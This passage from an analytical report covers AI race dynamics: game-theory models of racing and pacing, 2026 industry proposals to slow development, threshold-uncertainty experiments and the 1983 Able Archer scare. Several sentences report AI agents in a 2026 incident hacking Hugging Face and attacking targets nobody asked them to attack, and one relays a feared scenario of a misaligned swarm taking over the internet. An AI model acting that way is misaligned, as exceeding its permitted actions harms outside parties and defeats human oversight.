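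Firms can also make the opposite mistake and pace when they could safely have gone faster. The two errors don't cancel out, because the hazard depends only on the frontier, so the most reckless competitor sets the level of safety for everyone. Suppose two firms are tied, and one knows the hazard is 1.2 while the other thinks it is 0.3 and races. The better-informed firm can't lower the frontier by slowing down. It would lose profit and gain no safety, so it races too.

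The problem grows with the number of competitors. If each has an independent 20 percent chance of underestimating the hazard badly enough to race, the chance that at least one does so is 36 percent with two competitors and 67 percent with five. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. If competitors relied on the same tests and forecasts, their errors would be more correlated, which would lower the chance that at least one is wrong but raise the chance that all of them are.

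### Hidden capabilities

AI companies can use a model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their second model by making a firm's new capability visible, profitable and risky only after a fixed deployment lag *L*. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can then race unseen for the length of the lag and build up a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). It keeps this lead permanently, even after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

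The longest lag at which pacing can hold depends on the hazard. With the same numbers as before, pacing can't hold at any lag if the hazard is below 0.5. It can hold at a lag of up to 0.09 units of time if the hazard is 0.6, up to 0.35 if it is 0.8, and up to 0.87 if it is 0.95. At a hazard of 1.0 or more, pacing can hold at any lag, but so can mutual racing, because a firm tied with a racing rival doesn't lower the frontier by slowing down alone.

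In the model, only deployed systems create risk, so it probably understates the problem. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, recounts how in 2026 an OpenAI system being used internally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An undeployed system can evidently cause harm before any rival knows it exists.

In their first model, from July, Fudenberg and Koh study a different delay, the time a firm takes to learn that its rival has stopped. If this delay is long enough, a firm that stops waits too long to get anything in return, and it becomes an equilibrium for firms to race until disaster. In their example, the delay alone is not much of a threat, because it would have to average more than 15 units of time, while racing brings disaster after one unit on average.

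Distrust can be a greater problem. Suppose the average delay is two units and each firm suspects that the other may be irrational and never stop. The paper's formulas imply that every equilibrium is a race to disaster if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 percent. Above about 17 percent, a rational firm gains by stopping first, even without knowing what its rival will do. So little trust is needed because, in this example, a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as racing. A firm that cared less about the distant future would need more trust.

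Better monitoring can sometimes undermine an agreement to stop. If two firms agree to stop on the same day, each may be tempted to keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped, and this temptation is stronger when confirmation comes quickly. When trust is just under 9 percent, the agreement fails once the average delay in confirmation drops below about 2.3 units of time, and stopping becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.6.

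### A shared loss that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first drafted in December 2025, argues that shared danger gives rivals no reason to hold back at all. Two players are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual work a human can. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader wins a prize *V* while the follower gets nothing. Otherwise both suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. The payoffs are

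leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

The leader and the follower lose the same amount in a catastrophe, so the loss cancels out when a player compares leading with following. The player prefers to lead whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose π is 0.8, *V* is 100, *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000. Deploying first is worth −130 and coming second is worth −200, so the player deploys despite expecting a loss. If *D* rises to 10,000, the payoffs become −1,930 and −2,000, and deploying first is still better by 70. Tan calls the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, players deploy for any prize above 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 262.5. Making the catastrophe ten times worse raises the break-even prize to about 2,500, while players still deploy for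 any prize above 12.5.

Players who trust their own safety work more than their rival's have a stronger motive to deploy. If a player thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.85 and its rival's with probability 0.80, going first seems to the player to reduce the risk to everybody. When *D* is 1,000, that reduction is worth 50, which exceeds the cost of deploying, so the player would deploy even for a prize of zero. A player who fears catastrophe more therefore has more reason to deploy first.

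For the same reason, Tan expects that "warning shots", disasters that are serious but survivable, won't deter the players. A warning shot may convince both players that *D* is larger than they thought, but *D* doesn't affect the decision. Tan thinks a warning shot could work only if it led governments to change the payoffs, either by making the deployer alone liable for unsafe deployment or by guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. In the example above, the guaranteed share would have to be about 49 percent to make players as cautious as society would want.

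### Why the models disagree

Tan's follower can't avoid the catastrophe by waiting, because the other player is about to deploy. Tan compares this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive if its rival doesn't attack either. This difference in what each player expects the other to do is the only reason players hold back in the standoff but deploy AGI despite the risk of catastrophe. In the standoff, waiting is worth about zero, and the prize needed to justify a first strike rises with *D*. With Tan's numbers, that prize is 262.5, which is also the point at which deploying AGI starts to have a positive expected value.

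If the AGI players are also allowed to expect each other to wait, restraint becomes possible again. Deploying yields −130 whatever the rival does. Waiting yields zero if the rival also waits and −200 if the rival deploys, so each player does what it expects the other to do. Tan's payoffs therefore support two equilibria, much like the middle regime of Fudenberg and Koh's September model. The cancellation argument describes the worse equilibrium, in which both players deploy.

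Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon reached the optimistic conclusion in a 2025 paper for RAND. As Tan describes it, two players choose whether to cooperate before the race starts, and cooperation becomes stable once the expected harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the race is already under way and that a rival's acceleration is "the default", which is an empirical claim that can't be proved or refuted mathematically.

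In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They find four possible situations: both states pause out of self-interest, both race, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so, or a frightened leader pauses while a desperate laggard races. Which one arises depends mainly on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be, along with the gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain the technology is.

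A simpler version shows how much the result depends on beliefs about risk. Two equal states are in a winner-take-all race. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning if both pause, and a state that races alone is sure to finish first. At a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, breaking the pause is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is less than 2.3 times as bad as victory is good, and few governments would rate human extinction that low. If the states believe the risk is 1 percent, the threshold rises to 49 times. Rivals who underestimate the risk can therefore abandon a pause they would otherwise keep. If one state is going to race anyway, the harm from catastrophe cancels out of the other's decision, as it does in Tan's model.

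Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite polls in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. But the model depends on how much the officials who decide fear uncontrolled AI, which polls of the public don't measure.

Tan's conclusion also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage over the losers. A modest consolation prize would change Tan's result little, though. If the loser kept 30 percent of the prize in Tan's model, players would still deploy for any prize above about 31. But sharing the catastrophe may matter less than Tan suggests. *To regulate or not* (2019) simulated races in which a disaster hit only the careless players and races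 in which it hit everyone, and found little difference between the two.

### The 2026 proposals to pace the frontier

Two heads of AI companies have described a position much like that of the rivals in these models. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

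In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have signed. It warns that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

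Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for companies to slow down. Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. A more capable swarm that was equally misaligned might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, Amodei feared. The essay proposes three steps:

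1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

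Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon backed the call (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). This is some evidence against Tan's prediction about warning shots, since an incident that did little damage helped persuade the leader of a top company to ask for a slowdown. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) also called the year's incidents a "warning shot". But the evidence is weak, because a company gives up much less by endorsing a slowdown than by slowing down. Tan could also reply that the incident will have worked as a warning only if it leads to rules that change the payoffs.

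Amodei's steps fit the September model fairly well. Embedded evaluators would shorten the time a company can race unseen, which is why Fudenberg and Koh recommend them. Agreement among companies could move them from the racing equilibrium to the pacing one if they are in the middle regime. The third step matters because whoever is furthest ahead sets the frontier, so an agreement that leaves out a country able to take the lead would fail as soon as that country pulled ahead. Other writers would instead rely on threats to sabotage a rival's data centers.

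Critics doubt both the motives behind proposals to slow the race and their feasibility. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive proposed to slow the race. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings from the investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which objected to an earlier moratorium proposal on the grounds that acting alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

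Karpf's point concerns incentives as well as motives. Amodei expects coordinated pacing to give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, by contrast, the leader gives up its advantage by waiting at the safety threshold while the follower races to catch up. A company that is behind has less reason to accept an arrangement that keeps it behind, and more reason to cheat.

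The companies would also have to decide how fast is safe. Evaluators inside a company can check whether it has kept to an agreed limit much more easily than whether the limit is low enough.

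## Laboratory experiments on groups facing an uncertain threshold

Competitors who agree to hold back have to choose a limit, though they may know only roughly where the danger begins. Economists and psychologists have studied this problem by paying volunteers to play a game in which a whole group can lose its money at once. The researchers mostly had climate change in mind, but the game applies to any shared catastrophe that people can avoid by giving something up.

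### The threshold game

Each player starts with some money and can pay part of it into a common account. If the group's total reaches a threshold, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, they all lose money, including those who paid generously. The payments represent costly restraint, such as burning less coal, so falling short represents crossing a catastrophe threshold.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students play in groups of ten. The game went as follows:

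1. Each player gets €11, enough for ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. A separate €20 covers any losses.
2. Each player proposes a total for the group and pledges a personal contribution. Everyone sees the proposals and pledges, but nobody has to keep to them.
3. All the players decide at the same time how many chips to pay in.
4. Each player receives €0.05 for every chip that anyone paid in. If the total is below the threshold, each player also loses €15.

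Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions of the experiment, with ten groups in each. When the threshold was uncertain, a computerized spinning wheel picked it after everyone had contributed.

| What the players knew | Mean chips paid per group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss both known | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided catastrophe |
| Threshold known, loss uncertain | 156 | 10 of 10 groups avoided catastrophe |
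| Threshold uncertain, loss known | 77 | Catastrophe at least 80% likely in every group |
| Threshold and loss both uncertain | 80 | Catastrophe at least 80% likely in every group |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined it. When the loss was known but the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the average group pledged about 158 chips and contributed 77. Most players in these groups contributed either nothing or just their ten low-value chips. Only 18 percent contributed as much as they had pledged, compared with 98 percent when the threshold was known.

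Nine out of ten of these groups paid too little to reach even the lowest possible threshold. Members saw one another's payments before the wheel turned, so they could work out that they had already failed. The experiment is therefore evidence that uncertainty can stop people from trying to avoid a threshold, but not that people who are trying will cross it by accident.

### Why an uncertain location is worse than uncertain damage

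Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players have contributed 135 between them. A player who contributes 15 reaches the threshold. The last of those chips costs €1 and prevents a loss of €15. If the loss could instead be anything from €10 to €20, the last chip would still prevent a loss of at least €10, so it would be well worth contributing.

If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Every chip also returns €0.05 to each player, so a player who spends €1 on an expensive chip gets back €0.20. The other nine players also get €0.20 each, which makes the chip worth €2 to the group. If all ten players pay in all their chips, each ends up with €10, not counting the €20 that covers losses. If they pay in only the cheap ones, each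 ends up with nothing. Each player therefore does better by keeping the expensive chips, even though all ten would be better off if everyone paid in full.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how narrow the range must be before self-interest favors paying. Let *X* be the loss, *c* the price of an expensive chip, *b* the return on each chip and *R* the width of the range. If the others are doing their share, another chip is worth buying when *X*/*R* + *b* is at least *c*, which means

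*R* ≤ *X*/(*c* − *b*) = 15/0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips.

To test this, they compared three new ranges with the known threshold and the widest range from 2012, for a total of 500 students.

| Possible thresholds | What one more expensive chip returns to its buyer | Mean chips paid per group | Groups avoiding catastrophe | Players who paid what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
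| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 154 | 4 of 10 for certain, the others with a 30–80% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 117 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 113 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 77 | None for certain, one with a 7% chance | 18% |

Behavior changed sharply where the formula predicted. Widening the range of possible thresholds from 10 chips to 20 made every group fail. When the threshold could be anywhere from 140 to 160 chips, the most generous group contributed 139, one short of the lowest possible threshold.

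The same formula gives some reason for optimism, because the tolerable range grows with the loss. If failure cost €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would be about 158 chips, and each player would still have a reason to contribute even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. AI companies that believe they are risking everyone's lives might therefore cooperate despite very wide uncertainty. I think this is the best argument against applying the experiment directly to AI, but it has two weaknesses.

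The loss has to be large compared with what restraint requires giving up, and the leading companies would also give up a great deal. Paying nothing is still an equilibrium however large the loss is, because a player who expects the others to pay nothing can't reach the threshold alone. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the loss at €15 in all five versions, so they didn't test whether a larger one would help.

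### When nobody knows the odds

Players in these games knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, withheld that information from some of their 180 students. Groups of six played for ten rounds. Each player had €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 a round, and everyone lost 90 percent of their remaining money if the group's total fell short of the threshold.

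Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240. The rest knew the possible values but not the odds, a situation economists call ambiguity. A student who was sent to another room and not told why chose how to distribute 52 balls among the 13 values, and a ball drawn at the end set these groups' threshold.

Groups paid an average of €121 when they knew the threshold, €101 when they knew only the odds and €83 when they knew neither (ambiguity). All ten groups that knew the threshold reached €120, as did two of the ten that knew only the odds and none of the ten that knew neither. The gap between a known threshold and either kind of uncertainty is statistically well supported, but the further drop under ambiguity is less certain. There were only ten groups of each kind, and their totals varied widely, from €26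 to €118 under ambiguity. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, a 2024 study of a game about a settlement on Mars, describes the wider evidence on ambiguity as mixed.

Much of the drop from €121 to €101 also had nothing to do with selfishness. Each payment leaves the group with less money to protect, so further payments protect less. With known odds, a group acting as one person would have paid about €100 and accepted a 54 percent chance of catastrophe. Purely selfish players would have paid €40 at most. The students paid almost exactly €100, so they cooperated about as well as they could have.

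Players' early payments mattered more than their proposals. Under both kinds of uncertainty, groups that paid more in the first round also paid more afterwards, while under ambiguity players' proposals hardly predicted their payments. The group that paid €26 in total had paid €6 in the first round, and the group that paid €118 had paid €14. In a questionnaire afterwards, 40 percent of players facing ambiguity said they had paid less than planned because others had paid little, compared with 3 percent of those who knew the threshold.

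### Warnings that arrive halfway

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether better information could solve the problem of an uncertain threshold, using nearly the same ten-round game with 240 people at an Australian university. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups got a surprise early-warning signal that narrowed the range to either $84–$156 (a wide warning) or $108–$132 (a narrow warning).

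The average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90 percent when the threshold was known and 42 percent when it was uncertain. The wide warning made no real difference, at 38 percent. The chance was 61 percent with the narrow warning, but with ten groups per version the increase could be luck. The narrow warning did clearly raise payments in the second half of the game.

After the narrow warning, groups could have made themselves completely safe by paying $132, but only two of the ten did so. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left a 50 percent chance of disaster. If each of the six players paid $20, they would take home an average of $11 each, compared with a certain $18 if each paid $22. Most groups therefore left no safety margin, even though they knew the threshold was uncertain and a margin was cheap. This counts against the hope that competitors who don't know exactly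 where a threshold lies will stay well back from it.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026), in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, then asked what happens when a warning reveals that the threshold is closer than people thought. They recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five, with 25 groups in each of six versions of the experiment. Each player had 40 tokens, worth £0.50 each, and the rules were otherwise much the same. In the table, a higher threshold means the danger is closer, because the group has to give up more to avoid it.

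| Threshold announced | Groups that paid at least 100 | Groups that paid at least 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | not compared |
| 50 to 150 | 80% | not compared |
| 150 | nearly all | 64% |
| 100 to 200 | nearly all | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | 90% | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 100% | 36% |

Uncertainty significantly lowered contributions when the average threshold was 150, but not when it was 100. The result at 100 goes against most earlier experiments. Hurlstone and colleagues explain the difference by what would be best for the group as a whole. With a threshold between 50 and 150, the best total contribution is about 119 tokens, more than the group would need if it knew the threshold was 100. With a threshold between 100 and 200, the best total is about 144, less than it would need if it knew the threshold was 150. The groups behaved roughly as this predicts.

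Even at the lower average, uncertainty about the threshold can leave a group in much more danger when it contributes just as much. A group that contributes 100 tokens is safe if the threshold is known to be 100, but it has only about an even chance of avoiding catastrophe if the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 150.

Even with a known threshold of 150, more than a third of groups failed to reach it. These groups had less to gain from cooperating than groups with a threshold of 100. At 150, a player who contributes a fair share of 30 tokens keeps 10 if the group succeeds, while one who contributes nothing keeps 4 after a catastrophe. At 100, the fair share is 20 and success leaves 20. Shared danger restrains people less when restraint requires a larger sacrifice, even if everyone knows exactly where the threshold is.

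Both warnings made groups pay much more in the second half, but neither made them significantly more likely to reach 150 than groups that had faced the range of 100 to 200 from the start. By the time the warnings came, the groups had spent half the game aiming at an easier target. Five players could pay at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so a group that had paid 60 by halfway could reach only 160, which was not enough to rule out catastrophe if the threshold might be as high as 165. A late warning can thus prompt more effort and still leave people past the threshold, a concern Barrett and Dannenberg had raised in 2014. They added that some tipping points may give no warning and that warning signals can produce false alarms.

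### Experiments where people kept cooperating

Uncertainty about the threshold doesn't always weaken cooperation. *Cooperation in the face of disaster* (Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson, 2025) reports a game played by 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines, in which disaster could strike repeatedly. Groups of four played 20 rounds, and each player had 20 units to divide per round. In one version, each round carried a 40 percent chance of a check, and a group that had contributed less than 60 units when a check came lost everything it had earned so far. In another, the required amount could be anything from 50 to 70. Players facing the uncertain requirement contributed significantly more, and their groups' contributions moved toward 70, the amount that was sure to be enough.

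This fits Barrett and Dannenberg's formula better than it might seem to, because the range was narrow and players soon had a lot to lose. Paying one more unit cost a player 0.6 units after the return from the common pot, and within the range it cut the chance of losing everything in that round by about 2 percentage points. It was therefore worth paying once the player had saved about 30 units, which took only a round or two. Players also learned from disasters they survived. After a failed check, groups didn't increase their payments in the next round, but they paid much more in the one after that. AI companies may not get the chance to learn from a catastrophe in this way.

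In *Avoiding an uncertain catastrophe* (Brown and Kroll, 2017), uncertainty lowered contributions, but they stayed surprisingly high even where selfish players would have contributed less. In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020), 256 Colombian fishers played a fishing game. Those facing thresholds kept their catches, on average, at levels that protected the group's future opportunities.

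### How far the results apply to AI companies

The groups in these experiments had four to ten members, close to the number of companies leading AI development. Other features of the experiments are less similar to AI competition.

Most of the players were students with a few euros at stake. The online and fishing experiments suggest that the results don't depend entirely on using students, but none of the experiments can reproduce stakes of billions of dollars or the survival of a company. Larger stakes could make players more or less cautious, since they raise both the loss from a catastrophe and what players give up by holding back.

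The players in each group were also usually equal, whereas AI companies differ in money, computing power and how much they have to lose. Inequality may matter less than one would expect. Brown and Kroll found that unequal wealth need not lower contributions. In *Challenging Conventional Wisdom* (2019), Waichman, Requate and colleagues found that groups whose members stood to lose different amounts avoided catastrophe more often than equal groups.

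A more serious difference is that the experimenters told everyone the range. Even the players who faced ambiguity knew that the threshold lay between €0 and €240, and they all had the same information. AI companies have no agreed range, and some of their leaders doubt that a catastrophic threshold is near. Capability tests might serve as early warnings, but the laboratory warnings were true, free and visible to everyone, and the players had no reason to doubt them. If a warning has to place the threshold within about 10 percent to change behavior even under those conditions, a disputed test result may well change little.

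The players paid to prevent a harm that would otherwise happen, while AI companies would mostly have to forgo gains. This could make restraint easier, because a company that is still below the threshold only has to stop, like the users in Diekert's model who stay at a level they have already survived. But uncertainty also causes problems in experiments about taking, which Barrett and Dannenberg review. Players claim shares of a common pool of unknown size, and everyone gets nothing if the total claimed exceeds the pool. When the range of possible sizes is much wider, people overestimate the pool, claim more for themselves and expect others to claim more too. This mistake is closer to an unnoticed crossing than anything in the payment games, because the players misjudge how much is safe to take.

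AI companies are also tempted to race ahead because they can take their rivals' customers, whereas a player who refused to pay in the games kept some money but took none from the others. The players also saw every payment, while companies can hide their most capable models. Both differences probably make cooperation harder for AI companies than it was in the laboratory.

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when a threshold is very uncertain, fear of crossing it won't deter anyone, and countries need penalties that they can impose on each other. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protected the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. When there is a penalty for exceeding an agreed limit, each competitor knows where the limit is, and its loss depends on its own behavior. AI companies could respond to such a limit even if they disagreed about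 where the real threshold was, but whoever set the limit would still have to guess how far below the threshold to put it.

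## The 1983 Able Archer exercise

A limit on rivalry protects the rivals only if each can tell whether the other is observing it. In November 1983 the United States and its NATO allies held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which they rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. During the exercise, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Some historians think the world came close to nuclear war that week, while others think little happened. If the first group is right, two governments that dreaded nuclear war nearly started one by accident over an event that one of them considered routine.

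### Soviet fear of a surprise attack

Soviet commanders in 1983 had lived through the German surprise attack of 1941. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) describes the newer threats they saw. The United States was developing missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles and command posts, and in March 1983 President Reagan announced a plan for a defense against any Soviet missiles that survived. Pershing II missiles, which Soviet officials claimed could reach Moscow, were due in West Germany at the end of the year. Together these threatened the second-strike forces on which mutual deterrence depends. Soviet planners also knew that an exercise can hide an attack, because they had used one as cover for their invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

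The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began Operation RYAN in 1981 to detect preparations for a nuclear strike. The name comes from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Its planners considered signs such as unusually full parking lots at government buildings, large blood drives, officials leaving dinners abruptly and the mass slaughter of livestock.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote the best-known American study of the episode, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The board found that by 1983 KGB stations had to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new. In London, none of the political officers working on RYAN believed that an attack was imminent. The station still sent alarming reports because Moscow kept asking for them, and the reports gave Moscow more reason to worry.

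RYAN also had a computer model meant to show when the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind that striking first might be justified. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that the model weighed 40,000 factors and put Soviet power in 1984 at 45 percent of American power. Miles argues that nobody would have gone to war on the basis of such a system. The East German spymaster Markus Wolf called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time". A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the central decisions about RYAN had not yet been made. The list of 292 indicators was not final until 1986.

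Miles argues convincingly that the computer system was unfinished in 1983, but KGB officers were already collecting and sending reports by hand.

### The autumn of 1983

Soviet-American relations were already bad when the exercise began. Kaplan (2021) recounts in *Apocalypse Averted* that 40 American warships approached the Soviet Pacific coast in April 1983, while naval aircraft simulated a bombing run over a military site in Soviet territory. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Later that month a Soviet satellite system falsely reported an American missile launch, and in October the United States invaded Grenada. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was too ill to appear in public. In June he had told a visiting American diplomat that war might come through miscalculation rather than evil intent.

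Able Archer was the last part of a series of NATO exercises that autumn, in which 170 flights had carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. It was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff practiced sending and receiving orders and few troops moved. In the script, Soviet forces used chemical weapons and crossed into West Germany on 4 November, and NATO responded with nuclear strikes on East European cities and then an all-out attack. The staff rehearsed the nuclear part from 7 to 11 November.

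The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that gets government records declassified, quotes a British intelligence summary of what was new in the 1983 exercise. NATO had substantially changed the procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war. Earlier exercises had started with NATO already at General Alert, but this time the staff also simulated the move from normal readiness through each stage of alert. Anyone listening in would have heard something more like the start of a real war.

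Some of the more alarming details are less certain. The advisory board was told that American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017) objects that the board gave no dates, so this may not have happened during Able Archer.

Kaplan writes that nobody running the exercise thought it might look provocative. But according to Miles, the National Security Council kept Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

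### The Soviet alert and Perroots's advice

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots was the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe. When he retired in 1989, he wrote a memorandum about the exercise. The State Department printed the memorandum in 2021 as part of an *Editorial Note* in its official history.

On the morning of 5 November 1983, Perroots read a report based on intercepted Soviet messages. Since 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had been on heightened alert, with orders to staff their command posts around the clock. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and keep it ready to leave within 30 minutes to "destroy first-line enemy targets". If the order applied to every regiment, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. One squadron asked to leave off its electronic jamming pods because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts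 guessed that it was loading its wartime weapons, a combination it had never carried before.

Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that this was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to raise the real readiness of American forces. Perroots advised against it, saying that they should watch carefully but that the evidence didn't justify an alert. Several days later the Soviet units returned to normal.

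Perroots didn't yet know how much else was happening. The Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland was on alert too, and according to a later American intelligence report, this alert included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Soviet units had also stopped flying, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The pause was easy to miss because it began on a Wednesday night, and the two weekdays without flights were followed by a weekend and a Soviet national holiday on Monday. The advisory board added that Soviet helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and that Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in earlier years.

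Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, reported that analysts in Moscow expected a Western attack to begin from State Orange, one of NATO's stages of alert. His report became public only after he defected in 1985. On 5 November, NATO forces were simulating State Orange. If Minter had ordered a real alert that day, Soviet observers would have seen American aircraft actually arming at the stage where their analysts expected an attack. They might then have readied more of their own forces, which the Americans would have seen in turn. Nobody knows how far this inadvertent escalation would have gone.

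Kaplan portrays Perroots as the one officer who interpreted the Soviet moves correctly and prevented a deadly escalation. But by Perroots's own account, he had too little evidence to recommend an alert, and he wrote in 1989 that he wasn't sure what he would have advised if he had known what he learned later. The advisory board called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

### What Western governments knew, and when

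Most of the important information reached the West after the exercise was over.

| Date | What Western officials learned or concluded |
|---|---|
| 5 November 1983 | Perroots reads that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany are on alert |
| About 9 November 1983 | Photographs show fully armed Soviet fighters at a base in East Germany, and the warning staff finally raise a warning |
| 2 December 1983 | An intelligence report describes the nuclear preparations of the 4th Air Army |
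| May and August 1984 | US intelligence estimates conclude that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent war |
| June 1984 | The CIA's director sends Reagan a list of unusual Soviet actions, which Reagan calls "really scary" |
| October 1985 | US agencies receive a report based on Gordievsky's debriefing after he defected |
| January 1989 | Perroots sends his memorandum to senior intelligence officials |
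| February 1990 | The advisory board completes its report |

According to Jones and colleagues, nobody mentioned the exercise or the Soviet reaction in the president's daily intelligence briefing while it was going on. Perroots recalled no unusual tension among American forces in Europe. If the exercise caused a near-miss, American leaders didn't know it at the time.

The Soviet side knew roughly when the exercise would take place. Soviet intelligence had followed earlier versions, and East German officers knew much of the 1983 script in advance. It is still unclear whether anyone with power in Moscow doubted that it was only an exercise.

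### The case that the danger was real

Gordievsky's account is the best-known evidence of Soviet fear. He remembered seeing an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November that reported an alert at American bases. He concluded from it that Moscow feared the countdown to war might have begun. But Gordievsky himself had never believed the West was about to attack, and he thought the panic over RYAN might be a ploy in Soviet internal politics.

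The advisory board studied hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. It had "little doubt" that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets, but found "the depth of that concern is difficult to gauge". It thought at least some Soviet forces were preparing to preempt a NATO strike or to answer one. Its most quoted conclusion is that the United States may have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The board was describing 1983 as a whole, though people often quote this as a verdict on the exercise.

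One of the board's better arguments is that the Soviets ordered many of their preparations in secret. A government that wants to intimidate a rival usually makes sure the rival notices. Secrecy makes more sense if commanders wanted to be ready for an attack without provoking one, although it would also fit preparations for a Soviet surprise attack.

Perroots's memorandum is valuable mainly because it doesn't depend on Gordievsky, who knew nothing of the military alert. American intelligence learned of the alert from intercepted messages. Perroots also recalled spending the six months after the exercise trying to interest colleagues in the alert, long before Gordievsky's fuller account arrived.

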